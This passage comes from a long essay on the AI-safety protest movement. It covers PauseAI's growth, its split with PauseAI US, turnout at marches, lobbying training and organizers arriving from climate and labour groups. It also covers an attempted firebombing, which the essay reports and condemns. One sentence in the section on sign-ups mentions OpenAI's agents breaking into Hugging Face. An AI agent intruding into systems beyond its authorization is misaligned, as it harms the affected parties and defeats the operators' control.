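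Some effective altruists thought the Centre had gone too far. The post *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong* accepts Vaughan's premises but argues for an official presence on social media. Another critic argued in *Revisiting EA's media policy* that the community had adopted its caution too quickly, without discussing what it was giving up. The critic also reported that the Centre's new head of communications agreed with much of this and planned to deal with the media much more actively.

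The fidelity model is a better argument against slogans than against organizing. Organizers rely mainly on personal conversation, which Vaughan also rated highly. But he wanted conversations to convey a large set of connected ideas accurately, while an organizer mostly listens, and then needs the other person to repeat the message to colleagues in her own words. People can't pass on a message this way if it only makes sense with a reading list. They could probably pass on "Don't build machines smarter than us until we know how to control them," which is close to what many safety researchers believe. The campaign loses some nuance, but it doesn't have to teach everyone it organizes ideas like comparative advantage.

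### Does calculating keep altruists at home?

Effective altruists often compare actions by their expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the good or harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This might keep them away from protests, because a single marcher almost never changes anything.

The arithmetic can point the other way. Take some invented numbers. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and one extra marcher has a 1 in 10 million chance of tipping the government into adopting it. With 8 billion people alive, the policy would save 8 million lives on average:

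8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000.

The marcher's share is that figure multiplied by her chance of tipping the decision:

8,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.8.

So an afternoon of marching is worth 0.8 expected lives. If giving $5,000 to a good charity would save a life, she would do about as much good by marching as by donating $4,000. Many effective altruists would also count people who might live in the future, which would make the figure much larger.

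Someone who cares only about herself reaches a different conclusion. Marching lowers her own risk of dying by 1 in 10 billion, which hardly justifies the trip, so she does better to free-ride by staying home while others march. Altruists don't have this reason to stay home, because they count the benefit to everyone. Rationalists have used this kind of reasoning to support civic action before, as in the 2012 LessWrong post *Voting is like donating thousands of dollars to charity*.

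The example assumes that any difference the marcher makes is good, but altruists have real doubts about that. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that protests help and a 40% chance that they do equally large harm, perhaps by making politicians see AI safety as a fringe cause. Her afternoon now saves 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.16, lives in expectation. If she reverses those odds, it loses 0.16 lives, and she ought to stay home and persuade her friends to do the same. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks a popular movement would do more harm than good.

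Altruists with these doubts could argue for years without marching. For them, a march could do a lot of good or a lot of harm, and a small change in their estimates can make a march that seemed good seem bad. A union member considering a strike for higher pay has an easier decision, because she knows which outcome she wants and whom the strike will hurt.

An expected value calculation can also leave out useful results short of the main goal. Elmore complains that effective altruists judge a campaign for a pause as if only a full international pause would count as success. She thinks getting politicians to take a pause seriously would also help weaker safety rules pass. The calculation can omit a person's influence on whether others join, too. In Granovetter's original crowd, the person with threshold 1 brings in 98 others by joining. Someone who decides whether to march by considering only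 her own effect on a senator ignores the friend who would come with her. None of this proves protest works, but anyone who relies on expected value ought to include these effects.

A person can also accept the arithmetic without acting on it, and spend the afternoon reading about AI policy instead. Eitan Hersh, a political scientist, calls this kind of behavior political hobbyism. In *Politics Is for Power* (2020), he argued that many educated Americans follow the news and argue online because they enjoy it, but do little of the work with other people that wins power. Elmore accused readers of the Effective Altruism Forum of something similar when she asked whether they were tired of watching AI "like a spectator sport".

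The charge is unfair to people who changed careers or took large pay cuts to work on AI safety. It better fits the many more people who read about AI risk, have strong opinions on it and have never called a legislator. But Hersh was describing educated people in general, so the charge is a weak reason to think rationalists would make worse organizers than other graduates.

### How the community sounds to other people

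Even if AI safety activists go to a union meeting, they may talk in a way that fails to engage the other people there. The best evidence on this is Leondar-Wright's *Missing Class* (2014). After 30 years as an activist, she studied 25 left-of-center groups in five American states in 2007 and 2008. She compared how activists from different social classes behaved, using nearly 100 transcripts of meetings and interviews. The meetings were attended by 362 people in total.

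One of the groups, a coalition of unions and their allies, asked a college-educated outsider, Zoe, to run its annual meeting on goals. Zoe opened with a long statement about strategic planning and leadership development. Then she split the 60 members into small groups and told them to put some recommendations "into the context of these benchmarks". Leondar-Wright sat with five older human services workers, who mostly ignored the questions and chatted about candidates, budget cuts and grandchildren. Only one small group, made up entirely of teachers, seemed to answer everything. When the others reported back, they named candidates to support and a developer who was trying to keep unions off a construction site. Zoe kept restating their points in general terms. By the end she found the discussion unclear, and two of the coalition's leaders said it had not helped them set priorities.

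The workers were not offended, and one of them, an industrial worker named Slim, told Leondar-Wright that the labor movement had needed more thinkers like Zoe. They seem to have understood her well enough, but they wanted to talk about other things, so the meeting produced no clear goals. The same could easily happen to an AI safety activist who asks a room of nurses for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe. Some might answer politely and then go back to discussing the scheduling software that management bought.

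Leondar-Wright found that lifelong working-class activists differed from college graduates in humor, vocabulary, long-windedness, and swearing, but that these differences did not usually cause problems for the groups. This is evidence that jargon alone does not drive people away. The activities an organizer chooses may matter more. ZNetwork's *Class and Leadership*, a review of her book, quotes her warning that exercises resembling school assignments can make a meeting less comfortable for people who felt alienated from their teachers. Effective altruist groups often introduce newcomers to their ideas through a course of readings and discussion, which works well for students but badly for people who disliked school.

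None of the groups she studied campaigned on AI, and she did not study rationalists. She said in Peace News' *Class matters* that more than half of her first guesses about class and activism had turned out to be wrong. Confident predictions about how a nurse will react to a rationalist could also be wrong.

Hedging is a separate problem from jargon. Stop the AI Race's demand that a lab pause is conditional on the other labs pausing too. The condition answers a serious objection, that a company that paused alone might fall behind, but it takes some explaining to a passerby. Elmore handles this by making two demands at each protest. The smaller one changes with the news and gives journalists something to report. The larger one is always to pause AI, and she assumes that most onlookers will never learn more than that.

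Rationalists can be honest about their doubts without hedging their demands. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing can tell the city to close it today without claiming that it will certainly fall. Similarly, campaigners who think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can say so and still ask plainly for a pause, if they think a pause would help.

### Elmore's charge of cowardice

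Elmore organized effective altruists for about a decade before founding PauseAI US, and no longer considers herself one. She thinks the community's main problem is a lack of courage. She made this charge most forcefully in early 2024, the day after a protest outside OpenAI.

Weeks before the protest, OpenAI had changed its rules on military use of its models and then taken a contract with the Pentagon. Elmore's press release mistakenly said that the company had broken its charter, which states its basic commitments, when it had only revised its usage policy. She says she spent hours tracking down and correcting the error, added notes saying the text had changed, and told the protesters' group chat. One protester thought this wasn't enough. That night he sent her a draft post that, as she read it, accused her of deceiving people and called for the community to restrain such protests.

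The accusation appalled her. She replied that she had made an honest mistake, that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organization, and that it did not need the community's approval. She also wrote that effective altruists were afraid to oppose AI companies or to describe the danger in words ordinary people understand, and that many cared more about belonging to a technical elite than about what happened to the world.

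Some readers agreed with her. A former OpenAI employee wrote that he had struggled with courage, especially while he worked there, and that peer pressure, money and status affect even people who think they are immune. Another commenter said they had found policy staff terrified of saying "extinction risk" or "pause". A reader of one of her later posts complained that the LessWrong ideals of stating an opponent's argument in its strongest form and revising one's probabilities had become a substitute for political action.

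Others thought Elmore had mistaken disagreement for fear. One commenter listed questions on which reasonable people differ, including how the public would receive a pause movement and how much safety work people can do inside AI companies. Another quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who had said that an early voluntary pause could use up the willingness to pause later, when it would matter more. Shulman was more open to a binding agreement among the great powers. Elmore answered that nobody can time a pause so precisely, and that the idea would grow more popular as people got used to it. Neither offered much evidence, but someone could hold Shulman's position without being a coward.

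The former employee's comment is better evidence for her charge, because he described pressure on himself. His account also suggests that effective altruist culture is not the only source of that pressure. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones, because they have more to lose. Similarly, a young researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic has more to lose by shouting outside its offices than a retired nurse does. Telling the researcher to be brave may help a little, but he would need less courage if 50 of his colleagues promised to come too.

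Elmore's manner became part of the dispute. On her late 2025 post, one reader warned that she was pushing away people who might support her. She accused him of threatening not to care about the problem because she had made him uncomfortable, and said that PauseAI didn't need him. Another commenter pointed out that he had worked with one of her staff on a project supporting grassroots lobbying. An organizer should be slow to send away someone like that. But Elmore had given up on persuading the forum as a whole, and another reader thought her anger attracted effective altruists who were already disillusioned, which could be true even if it also pushed other people away.

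The community has not rejected Elmore as thoroughly as her posts imply. One commenter checked the forum's votes and found that her posts on AI had mostly done well over about two years. Her group also ranked highly in the forum's donation election, in which users vote on how to divide a fund, though it narrowly missed receiving any money. One post that told readers to wake up and accused many of selling out scored only +3 from 60 votes, which suggests that many people voted each way. These votes came from forum users, however, and Elmore says her quarrel is mainly with the community's funders and leaders.

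### What the habits are good for

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI at the time, defended the community's culture of inquiry in 2023. He described two futures for AI safety and admitted that he had exaggerated both. He hoped that people would work on the technical problem because it fascinates them, and feared that the community would come to resemble the gloomier parts of the environmental movement and turn against its own most productive research. He compared this to how some environmentalists oppose nuclear power or carbon capture because they think these might make people feel better without solving the real problem.

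Ngo wanted AI development to go more slowly too, and he thought public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable. He worried about how campaigning for a pause would affect the people doing it. He doubted that success in activism would be worth losing a culture that tries to understand the situation clearly.

Ngo's critics replied that the two stories could be reversed. Researchers might enjoy themselves while making too little progress to matter, and activists might build a broad coalition, as environmentalists had when they helped move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Ngo granted that climate activists had done well at getting money for renewable energy. He thought alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, would be harder to speed up this way because it is less clear what counts as progress and money is less of an obstacle. Another reader said the community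 could accept what activists got right and reject what they got wrong.

That last suggestion is harder to follow than it sounds. If activists treat arguments as soldiers, they have a reason to keep quiet about the weak ones. But Ngo gave no example of a research community that lost its judgment after taking up activism, and Elmore's press release is a small example to the contrary. In the middle of a campaign, she withdrew a damaging claim about a company she wanted to stop, even though the truth was less damaging.

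In another example from the argument with Ngo, a reader asked him to mention in his post that he worked at OpenAI. The reader added that his own view of advertising had grown more favorable while he worked at Google. Ngo made the change in less than an hour. An organizer would be glad to have volunteers who take criticism that well. A union steward who admits that last month's rally failed, and can explain why, will plan a better one than a steward who calls every rally a success.

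Rationalists like to write down predictions and check them, which suits organizing well. Before one of McAlevey's structure tests, each volunteer leader could record how many people she expects to bring. A leader who predicts 12 and brings three can then find out why the other nine didn't come. The habit also helps with strategy. A group that doubts whether marches persuade anyone can hold a few small ones, ask onlookers what they understood, and drop the tactic if the answers are bad.

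Candor also helps with recruiting, at least in the long run. Volunteers who hear that one march will win a pause will probably quit when it doesn't. They would have less reason to feel cheated if organizers had told them that the campaign might take years and that nobody was sure it would work.

Whether criticism helps depends a good deal on its timing. Members of Yudkowsky's childhood synagogue also had objections, but they raised them before or after the fundraising appeal and let the pledges go ahead. An AI safety group could argue about its demand at Tuesday's meeting, march together on Saturday, and review its mistakes the following week.

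## Which organizing skills does the community have, and what have its own campaigns achieved?

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and it has been trying to organize people who worry about AI since then. It wants a halt to the development of the most capable AI models. Its three years of campaigns are a good test of what the AI safety community can do. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the group's name was inspired by an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. A handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

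Meindertsma recruited through Discord, a chat platform, and the group held weekly calls. Volunteers in other countries often began alone, handing out flyers or writing to politicians, and most had never organized anything. Some groups ended when their one or two busiest members moved away or ran out of time. In May 2024, about 20 people protested outside a government department in London, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). Many of the other protests that month were probably small too, since PauseAI said its protests covered 14 cities in 12 countries.

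The German chapter has since worked out a routine for starting local groups. A full-time volunteer looks for a local leader among existing volunteers or through effective altruist and AI safety circles. The two plan a first event, and the volunteer travels to the city to help with flyers and publicity. The new group then joins a monthly call with the others, and the national chapter keeps it going if its leader leaves. This resembles how other leaders taught Dale, the doctor in Han's study, to run a phone bank. But a chapter that looks for leaders among effective altruists will find few who work in a hospital or a warehouse.

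By mid-2026, PauseAI counted more than 15 national groups. The French one had over 100 paying members and its own paid staff, and had started ten local groups in about six months. A hundred members is very few for France, though paying dues shows more commitment than joining a Discord server. PauseAI says it has done all this on less than $600,000 since 2023. Until December 2025, about 20 people shared PauseAI's leadership, and different ones came to each meeting. Maxime Fournes, a former deep learning engineer who built the French chapter, now runs PauseAI with a small paid team.

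Most of these figures come from a PauseAI fundraising post, written when the group had enough money to last until October. At least one claim in the post is doubtful. PauseAI held its February 2026 march in London with Pull the Plug, and wrote that people who joined out of concern for present harms came to support a pause "of their own accord" at the assembly afterward. An attendee replied that each table had only listed its worries, and that the groups behind the march had agreed on the demand beforehand.

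### Two organizations with one name

PauseAI US, which Elmore founded, has its own leaders and legal status. In November 2025, PauseAI's website still listed her among the heads of its national chapters. In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the American and global organizations had "recently split acrimoniously". He took PauseAI Global's side and called the American side hostile and annoying, though he said they were not monsters.

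PauseAI Global says that the two take different approaches, and that its own is to look as mainstream as possible. It uses protests to show politicians how many people care, and leaves most of the detailed policy work to groups such as ControlAI, which briefs legislators. It also tries to stay on good terms with those groups.

PauseAI US refuses to work with AI companies, and Elmore has told volunteers that the movement needs "moralizing, confrontational advocacy". One of her staff defended this in a discussion of PauseAI Global's post. He agreed with her that it is wrong to take a job at an AI company you think may destroy humanity, and said he would include sales and design jobs. He also said that the organization's main work was getting volunteers across the country to meet congressional staff in their home districts, not Elmore's Twitter posts.

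Elmore had criticized one man for attending a conference with Anthropic employees. He replied that he objected to the personal nature of her attacks, and said he had asked both organizations to oppose them but both had refused. He also complained that PauseAI Global's post left out how closely the two organizations had worked together at first. Another reader went through Elmore's posts and liked a lot of what she found. These accounts help explain why the organizations would find it hard to cooperate, but they don't establish who ended the relationship.

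Even after the split, each organization will get some of the blame for what the other does, because most people will not notice the word "US" in a name. PauseAI Global also has no chapter of its own in the United States, where the leading companies are, and one potential donor gave this as his main reason for holding back. Keeping allies who dislike each other in one organization is part of an organizer's job, and PauseAI's leaders failed at it here.

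### Learning to lobby

A math teacher with no political connections began writing to Australian politicians in early 2025 and later helped found PauseAI Australia. In his experience, direct contact works, but far more slowly than he would like. One of his co-founders, who works in IT, spent about six hours on a first email to a politician. At the meeting that followed, a staffer said that AI policy was not the politician's department and that no constituent had ever raised it. This confused the volunteer, who had seen polls in which most Australians were worried about AI. The staffer may well have been telling the truth, since people can worry about something for years without writing to anyone about it.

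New volunteers in Australia now start with sample emails, and the chapter compares the replies that different versions get. An experienced member will come to a volunteer's first meeting or talk it over with them afterward. A volunteer in Tasmania sent one letter, was offered a meeting, and asked the teacher to go instead. The training is sensible and suits people who like to test things. The IT worker does advocacy despite still feeling unsuited to it in both temperament and skill.

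PauseAI Global and PauseAI US both train volunteers at conferences called PauseCon. The first took place in 2025. About 80 people from 15 countries attended the next one, in Brussels in February 2026, and PauseAI says that within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian chapter and another had begun organizing full time in Germany. One attendee, a software developer, had never met anyone in person who shared his fears about AI. He soon quit his job to volunteer full time. McAdam's research on the Freedom Summer volunteers also suggests that meeting other volunteers can make such a difference.

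PauseAI US held its own PauseCon in Washington in April 2026. Volunteers came from as far away as Idaho and Alaska, made signs, practiced lobbying and then met congressional staff. The organizers taught them to begin by asking each member of Congress to support a global treaty halting frontier AI development and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. If an office declined, they could ask it to support a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would require evaluation of advanced AI systems.

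Local organizers also told each other what had worked. One had talked to people waiting in line at a music festival, and several others planned to copy him. Another had followed up with his representative's office for weeks until it agreed to help. A third ran a petition table where people asked whether he was for or against AI and signed at once when he said he was against it. His signatures probably reflect how much people dislike AI more than his skill. Following up for weeks is a skill, though, and a group of hobbyists would have lost interest sooner.

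A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who attended in his own time, thought the meetings went well when one volunteer explained the technology and another explained the policy. He could not tell how persuasive the meetings had been, because congressional staff are polite to everyone. He also regretted not practicing how to get a meeting, which he thought was one of the hardest steps. PauseAI US's organizing director had booked meetings for at least 60 people himself, which was efficient for a conference but left the volunteers with less to teach others when they got home. PauseAI US hoped to grow from about 30 local groups to 75 that year.

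Until 2026, PauseAI Global had no way to count the participants in its campaigns. It got its first figures from Activoice, a tool that lets people send their representatives a personal email in under a minute. Twelve chapters used it around an AI summit in India, and supporters sent thousands of emails in 14 countries. Getting people to send these emails is mobilizing rather than organizing, but a chapter can now see who sent one and call them.

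### What the campaigns changed

PauseAI's list of its own achievements includes many emails, signatures and press mentions, but no laws. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and got 152 professors to sign a statement supporting limits on dangerous AI. Eight members of the European Parliament came to a PauseAI conference there in February 2026. One of them told the organizers that she agreed with them but needed more public support before she could act, which may have been sincere or may have been a polite refusal.

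The British chapter has a better claim to have changed what a company did. In 2025 it got 60 policymakers to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The news story about the letter revealed that the company had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. According to PauseAI, the institute got early access to the next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months later. DeepMind might have given access anyway, and PauseAI does not claim otherwise. Still, the chapter had done what McAlevey would call a small power-structure analysis by identifying a specific promise, a company that seemed to have broken it, and people whose opinion the company cared about.

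One French safety researcher who thinks PauseAI deserves funding was puzzled that so few prominent people supported it. His organization's survey had found that many people wanted to slow AI down, and a Future of Life Institute statement against superintelligence had won far more backing than a similar one by PauseAI. He wondered whether people agreed with PauseAI but did not want to be seen with it. Fournes replied that collecting signatures was a shallower task than building groups whose members persuade their friends. The tasks do differ, but prominent people bring in followers, much as McAlevey's organic leaders do in a workplace, so a group that puts them off loses a useful way to recruit.

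### How many people came

Michaël Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, held its first San Francisco march on March 21, 2026, and did not aim for the largest possible crowd. In Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, Trazzi said he chose a demand that leaders and employees at AI companies could support. The reporter, who attended, put the turnout at 200, compared with about 25 at earlier American AI safety protests.

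Estimates differ on whether the next march, in July, was bigger. The lowest, which Hindustan Times took from the San Francisco Chronicle, would mean almost no growth. The article *San Francisco*, from the small left-wing German outlet rf-news, reported about 350 marchers without saying who had counted them. It also listed six groups behind the march, including PauseAI, Stop AI and QuitGPT, and even 350 would be a modest turnout for that many groups.

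PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street on November 21, 2026. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported "hundreds" of marchers.

| Date and place | Organizer | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Brussels | PauseAI | A handful | PauseAI |
| May 2024, London | PauseAI | About 20 | ReadWrite |
| June 2025, London | PauseAI | A few dozen | Transformer |
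| February 2026, London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| | | 500 over the whole day | Pull the Plug |
| March 2026, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | 200 | Understanding AI |
| July 2026, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and allies | Over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle |
| | | About 350 | rf-news |
| | | About 400 | Financial Express |
| November 2026, London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds | Anews |

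The crowds have clearly grown since 2024. They grew most in London between June 2025 and February 2026, but the February march was the first of its kind that PauseAI held with a partner, so PauseAI can't take all the credit. The crowd sizes are reporters' and organizers' estimates, and "hundreds" in November could mean more or fewer people than in February.

MIRI has proposed a much larger event, a march on Washington that it will hold if 100,000 people sign up, as Astral Codex Ten reported. Economists call this an assurance contract, in which each person promises to act only if enough others make the same promise. It could bring out people with high thresholds in Granovetter's model, because someone who would march with 50,000 others but not with 200 can sign up without risking ending up in a small march.

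Signing is easy, though, and many signers would not make the trip. If only a third of them came, about 33,000 people would march, more than 80 times the highest turnout estimate for San Francisco in July. But if the list stops at 20,000 names, the march won't happen and nobody will learn how to run one. MIRI could avoid this by asking signers in each city to meet in the meantime. MIRI would also learn which signers can bring friends.

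### Skill or luck?

The Guardian reported that PauseAI's sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Formosa Deportiva republished the article, and the Croatian report *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, from srednja.hr, credits the same figures to the Guardian.

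The starting point fits PauseAI's earlier figures. In mid-2026 it was getting about 200 volunteer applications a month, or 46 a week, and twice that is 92. The 681 sign-ups in the week of Coxon's warning were about 15 times the mid-2026 rate. PauseAI's volunteers could not have become 15 times better at recruiting in three months, and their culture had hardly changed, so the news must explain most of the increase.

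Other groups grew around the same concerns without help from rationalists. The article describes a century-old Scottish countryside charity, best known for defending green belts, whose supporter list grew from 400 to 4,000 as it opposed data centers. In September 2025, well before the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting about a data center in Howell Township, Michigan, according to Understanding AI. The township has about 8,000 residents, and its planning meetings normally attract about three people. PauseAI had drawn a few dozen people in London that summer. Howell's residents had a building site to object to and a date on which officials would decide, so their higher turnout doesn't necessarily mean they were better organizers.

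Joseph Miller, who suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run PauseAI UK, noticed the same change on the street. That autumn, he found handing out flyers outside a London tube station easier than ever. People came up to him every few minutes, though the flyers were probably no better than before. Many wanted to talk about schoolchildren losing the ability to think or colleagues doing sloppy work with AI. Younger people were more likely to mention everybody dying.

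Skill still affects how much a group gains from such a week. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of Coxon's warning, and only a group with active chapters there could have done that so quickly. Fournes also said that many existing volunteers began giving PauseAI much more of their time. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that campaigners were outside Downing Street again in mid-September. A group that starts recruiting only after a shock will not have trained anyone before the public moves on.

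PauseAI has not published how many of the 681 are still active. If one in 20 stays for six months, the week of Coxon's warning brought it 34 volunteers. If three in ten stay, it brought 204, about twice the paying membership of the French chapter. Even before the surge, PauseAI said newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in, which it blamed on a lack of money. More organizers would help, and so would making better use of the people it has. Giving newcomers real responsibilities, as Han's active chapters did, costs little. PauseAI could try this in half its chapters to test whether it keeps recruits.

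### Staying on message

PauseAI Global licenses its name to chapters and can revoke the license. Each chapter accepts a charter and a code of conduct. Local groups pass press requests to their national chapter, and important ones go on to the communications director. The rules are meant to keep a fast-growing movement from becoming something its founders did not want.

The community's campaigns have not so far agreed on a single message. The math teacher in Australia thinks about half of the people who join there care more about other problems with AI than about extinction. He lets them join, but he brings conversations with politicians back to extinction. In London, a supporter considering a donation complained that PauseAI's speaker at the February march had not mentioned extinction, and that the group's appeals to members of Parliament had also left it out. By November, all the marchers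 quoted in Yeni Şafak were talking about extinction, including a man of 60 and another of 24. A reporter chose these few people, so their quotes don't prove that everyone there agreed.

Popular communicators are harder to control than chapters. John Sherman, the television producer from Baltimore, no longer works with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, and speaks through his own podcast and organization. He was also part of the debate after an attack on Sam Altman's home.

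On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb the house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. Goldman reports that he had joined PauseAI's Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which said it was "time to actually act". PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. Elmore was on her way to the PauseCon in Washington when reporters began asking her about him. She pointed out that the server was public and belonged to the global organization, and that PauseAI US vets its volunteers.

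Her record made this answer more believable. She had expelled two men for wanting to break the law in their protests, and they went on to found Stop AI. In 2024, PauseAI's leaders had similarly told a reporter that they wanted to be the moderate base of a larger movement. A group that had tolerated talk of sabotage for years would have found it much harder to defend itself within a day.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of both groups, pointed to a documentary in which Elmore tells Sherman how urgent the danger is. She agreed that Elmore never advocates violence, but argued that frightening young people with talk of imminent extinction will drive some of them to violence anyway. Mauro Lubrano, who studies violence against technology, warned against lumping people who want regulation together with people who want to destroy machines. He thinks ignoring their concerns also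 makes violence more likely. A single attack is not enough evidence to tell which of them is right.

PauseAI can vet the people who represent it, but not everyone who reads its public server. It could watch the server more closely and have someone call any member who sounds desperate. Stop AI says that the same man asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. The moderators said yes and he stopped posting, but nobody seems to have found out why he was asking.

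### Organizing inside the companies

The community's best prospects for organizing may be at the AI companies, where it has the most friends. Trazzi has been trying to reach their staff by protesting outside. In September 2025, he and another protester, Denys Sheremet, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office for about two and a half weeks. They wanted the company to promise to stop releasing new models if every other company did the same. They stopped for health reasons before getting an answer.

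Four months later, a journalist at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies joined in, and he said, "I think so." Trazzi counts this as a success, though Hassabis might have given the same answer without the strike. Trazzi told Understanding AI that support from Google employees had been crucial to the strike, and he then aimed the March protest at Anthropic employees who had joined because they thought the company would be careful. He had worked out whom his target depended on, as an organizer should, but protesting outside people's offices is a slow way to get to know them.

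Some employees at AI companies have begun to organize. After Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all endorsed slowing down in September 2026, staff at several companies wanted to hold them to it. Astral Codex Ten reported that Pamela Mishkin had set up the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to bring them together. Employees who press only their own company to slow down may help a rival get ahead, so it makes sense to form a coalition that can make the same demand of every company at once.

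Cassie Pritchard is trying to organize a labor union devoted to AI safety. Alexander joked that this was why the community should keep a few socialists around. People who have spent years on LessWrong know a lot of AI researchers, but they rarely know how to start a union, and someone like Pritchard could teach them.

A union would be the hardest test yet of the community's skills. McAlevey's standard would fit it well because organizers could count their supporters team by team. They could start with the signers of an open letter such as "Pacing the Frontier", but signing a letter does not commit anyone to refusing work. The signers may also all come from the safety teams, and a company could train its next model without them, so organizers would need the engineers who run the training.

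They could begin with a small structure test, such as a lunch about what the company promised in September. One supporter on each engineering team would invite her colleagues, and nobody would have to risk their job by attending.

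## What changes when organizers come from other movements?

In 2026, organizers with experience in climate, labor and conservative groups began to campaign on AI. Some started their own groups, and others took over groups that people in the AI safety community had founded. They had skills and contacts that PauseAI's volunteers mostly lacked, and their own ideas about what to demand.

Pull the Plug was only a few months old when it partnered with PauseAI on the February march in London. Transformer reports that the group's founders are Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public would hear evidence and decide how companies may develop AI. Lurken knew how to campaign for an assembly because Extinction Rebellion had asked for one on climate change.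 Britain held a climate assembly in 2020, but Parliament was free to ignore its advice, and Extinction Rebellion had never won a binding one.

The partnership attracted people whom PauseAI had seldom reached. Transformer's reporter met three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag, and a musician who thought people should need a license to use AI. Many marchers complained about data centers' water use. Global Action Plan, an environmental charity that was coordinating protests against data centers that weekend, supported the march. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had dominated the week's AI news, but the marchers the reporter asked had not been following it. A few interviews are weak evidence about a crowd of 300, but regulars on the AI safety forums would have known about the dispute.

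The speakers were just as mixed. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, while Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners did not have to choose between present harms and future catastrophes. That is easy at a march, where each speaker gets a turn, but it would be harder in a negotiation with a minister who offers to act on only one of the two. Transformer did not report who pays for Pull the Plug.

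### Humans First divides

Humans First set out to unite the American left and right against the AI companies. According to *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an attack on the group in the conservative newsletter The Dossier, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated Humans First in California, and a correspondent for Steve Bannon's show *War Room* joined as a co-founder. Zhang also co-founded the Center for AI Safety. In a later article, The Dossier says that both men had day jobs at the Center, which has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. These links do not show that Moskovitz's money paid for Humans First, though The Dossier writes as if they do.

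In April 2026, according to The Dossier, Humans First named Amy Kremer as its chair and announced that it would now work only with conservative activists. Its progressive staff would leave to form their own organization. Kremer had organized on the right before, as chair of the Tea Party Express. The Dossier's account of the group's earlier, bipartisan phase seems accurate on at least one point, since Transformer identified Alex McCoy that spring as the group's head of left coalition.

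The Dossier took the sudden change as proof that Humans First had no real members, since real members would have revolted. It is reasonable to guess that members didn't make the decision, but that doesn't mean Kremer or the departing progressives were insincere. Few people in the AI safety community are conservatives, and a Republican activist is more likely to listen to Kremer than to someone who shares an office with McCoy.

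Dividing by party could also turn AI safety into a partisan issue. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), the LessWrong user garrison argued that this fear is exaggerated when the public already agrees with the cause. For example, Trump retreated on tariffs under intense partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular and the criticism was hurting him. When Senator Bernie Sanders opposed Flock cameras, which read license plates, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed with him. So garrison wants donors to fund groups on both sides, as corporations do, and doubts that many groups would refuse the money.

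The criticism worked in all of these examples, and garrison did not look for cases in which it backfired. Voters could also see higher prices or a camera on their street for themselves, but they can't see the danger from a future AI system, so they may rely more on what their party's leaders say about it. The argument is stronger for rules on today's AI products, which people use every day, than for a treaty on superintelligence.

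### A founder makes way for an organizer

Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 and handed it over seven months later to a new executive director, Jon Warnow. Warnow had co-founded the climate group 350.org, helped organize the People's Climate March and worked on presidential and congressional campaigns. Humans in Control said that its main task was now to build a grassroots organization over several years, and that Warnow had far more experience with this. Gates would look for a job that better suited their comparative advantage. In this case at least, someone from the AI safety community decided that the community's own people should not lead the organizing.

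Humans in Control wants the winner of the 2028 presidential election to take serious executive action on AI early in 2029. Its longer-term goal is an international agreement against building superintelligence unless there is strong scientific evidence that people can control it. It recruits in states that will probably vote early in the primaries, where volunteers can question candidates who have not settled their positions. A candidate in a crowded primary may well spend ten minutes with 20 local voters, who would have little chance of getting a sitting president's attention.

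The group uses what organizers call a snowflake model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders who recruit and lead their own teams. If one staff member trains five leaders and each of them recruits eight people, the staff member has brought in 45 volunteers but needs to stay in close touch with only five. The model fails if the leaders' teams fall apart when the staff member moves on.

Humans in Control said in its announcement that people were clearly willing to take part, but that it was too early to know whether they would stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that could run without close supervision. It also worried that in-person organizing might grow too slowly to matter by 2028, and that people who cared about present harms might not want to organize around losing control of AI. An outsider could check in a year whether these doubts were justified. A smaller test was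 due on November 14, when the group planned for volunteers to give presentations on AI risk in towns across the country.

### Irreplaceable and the October walkout

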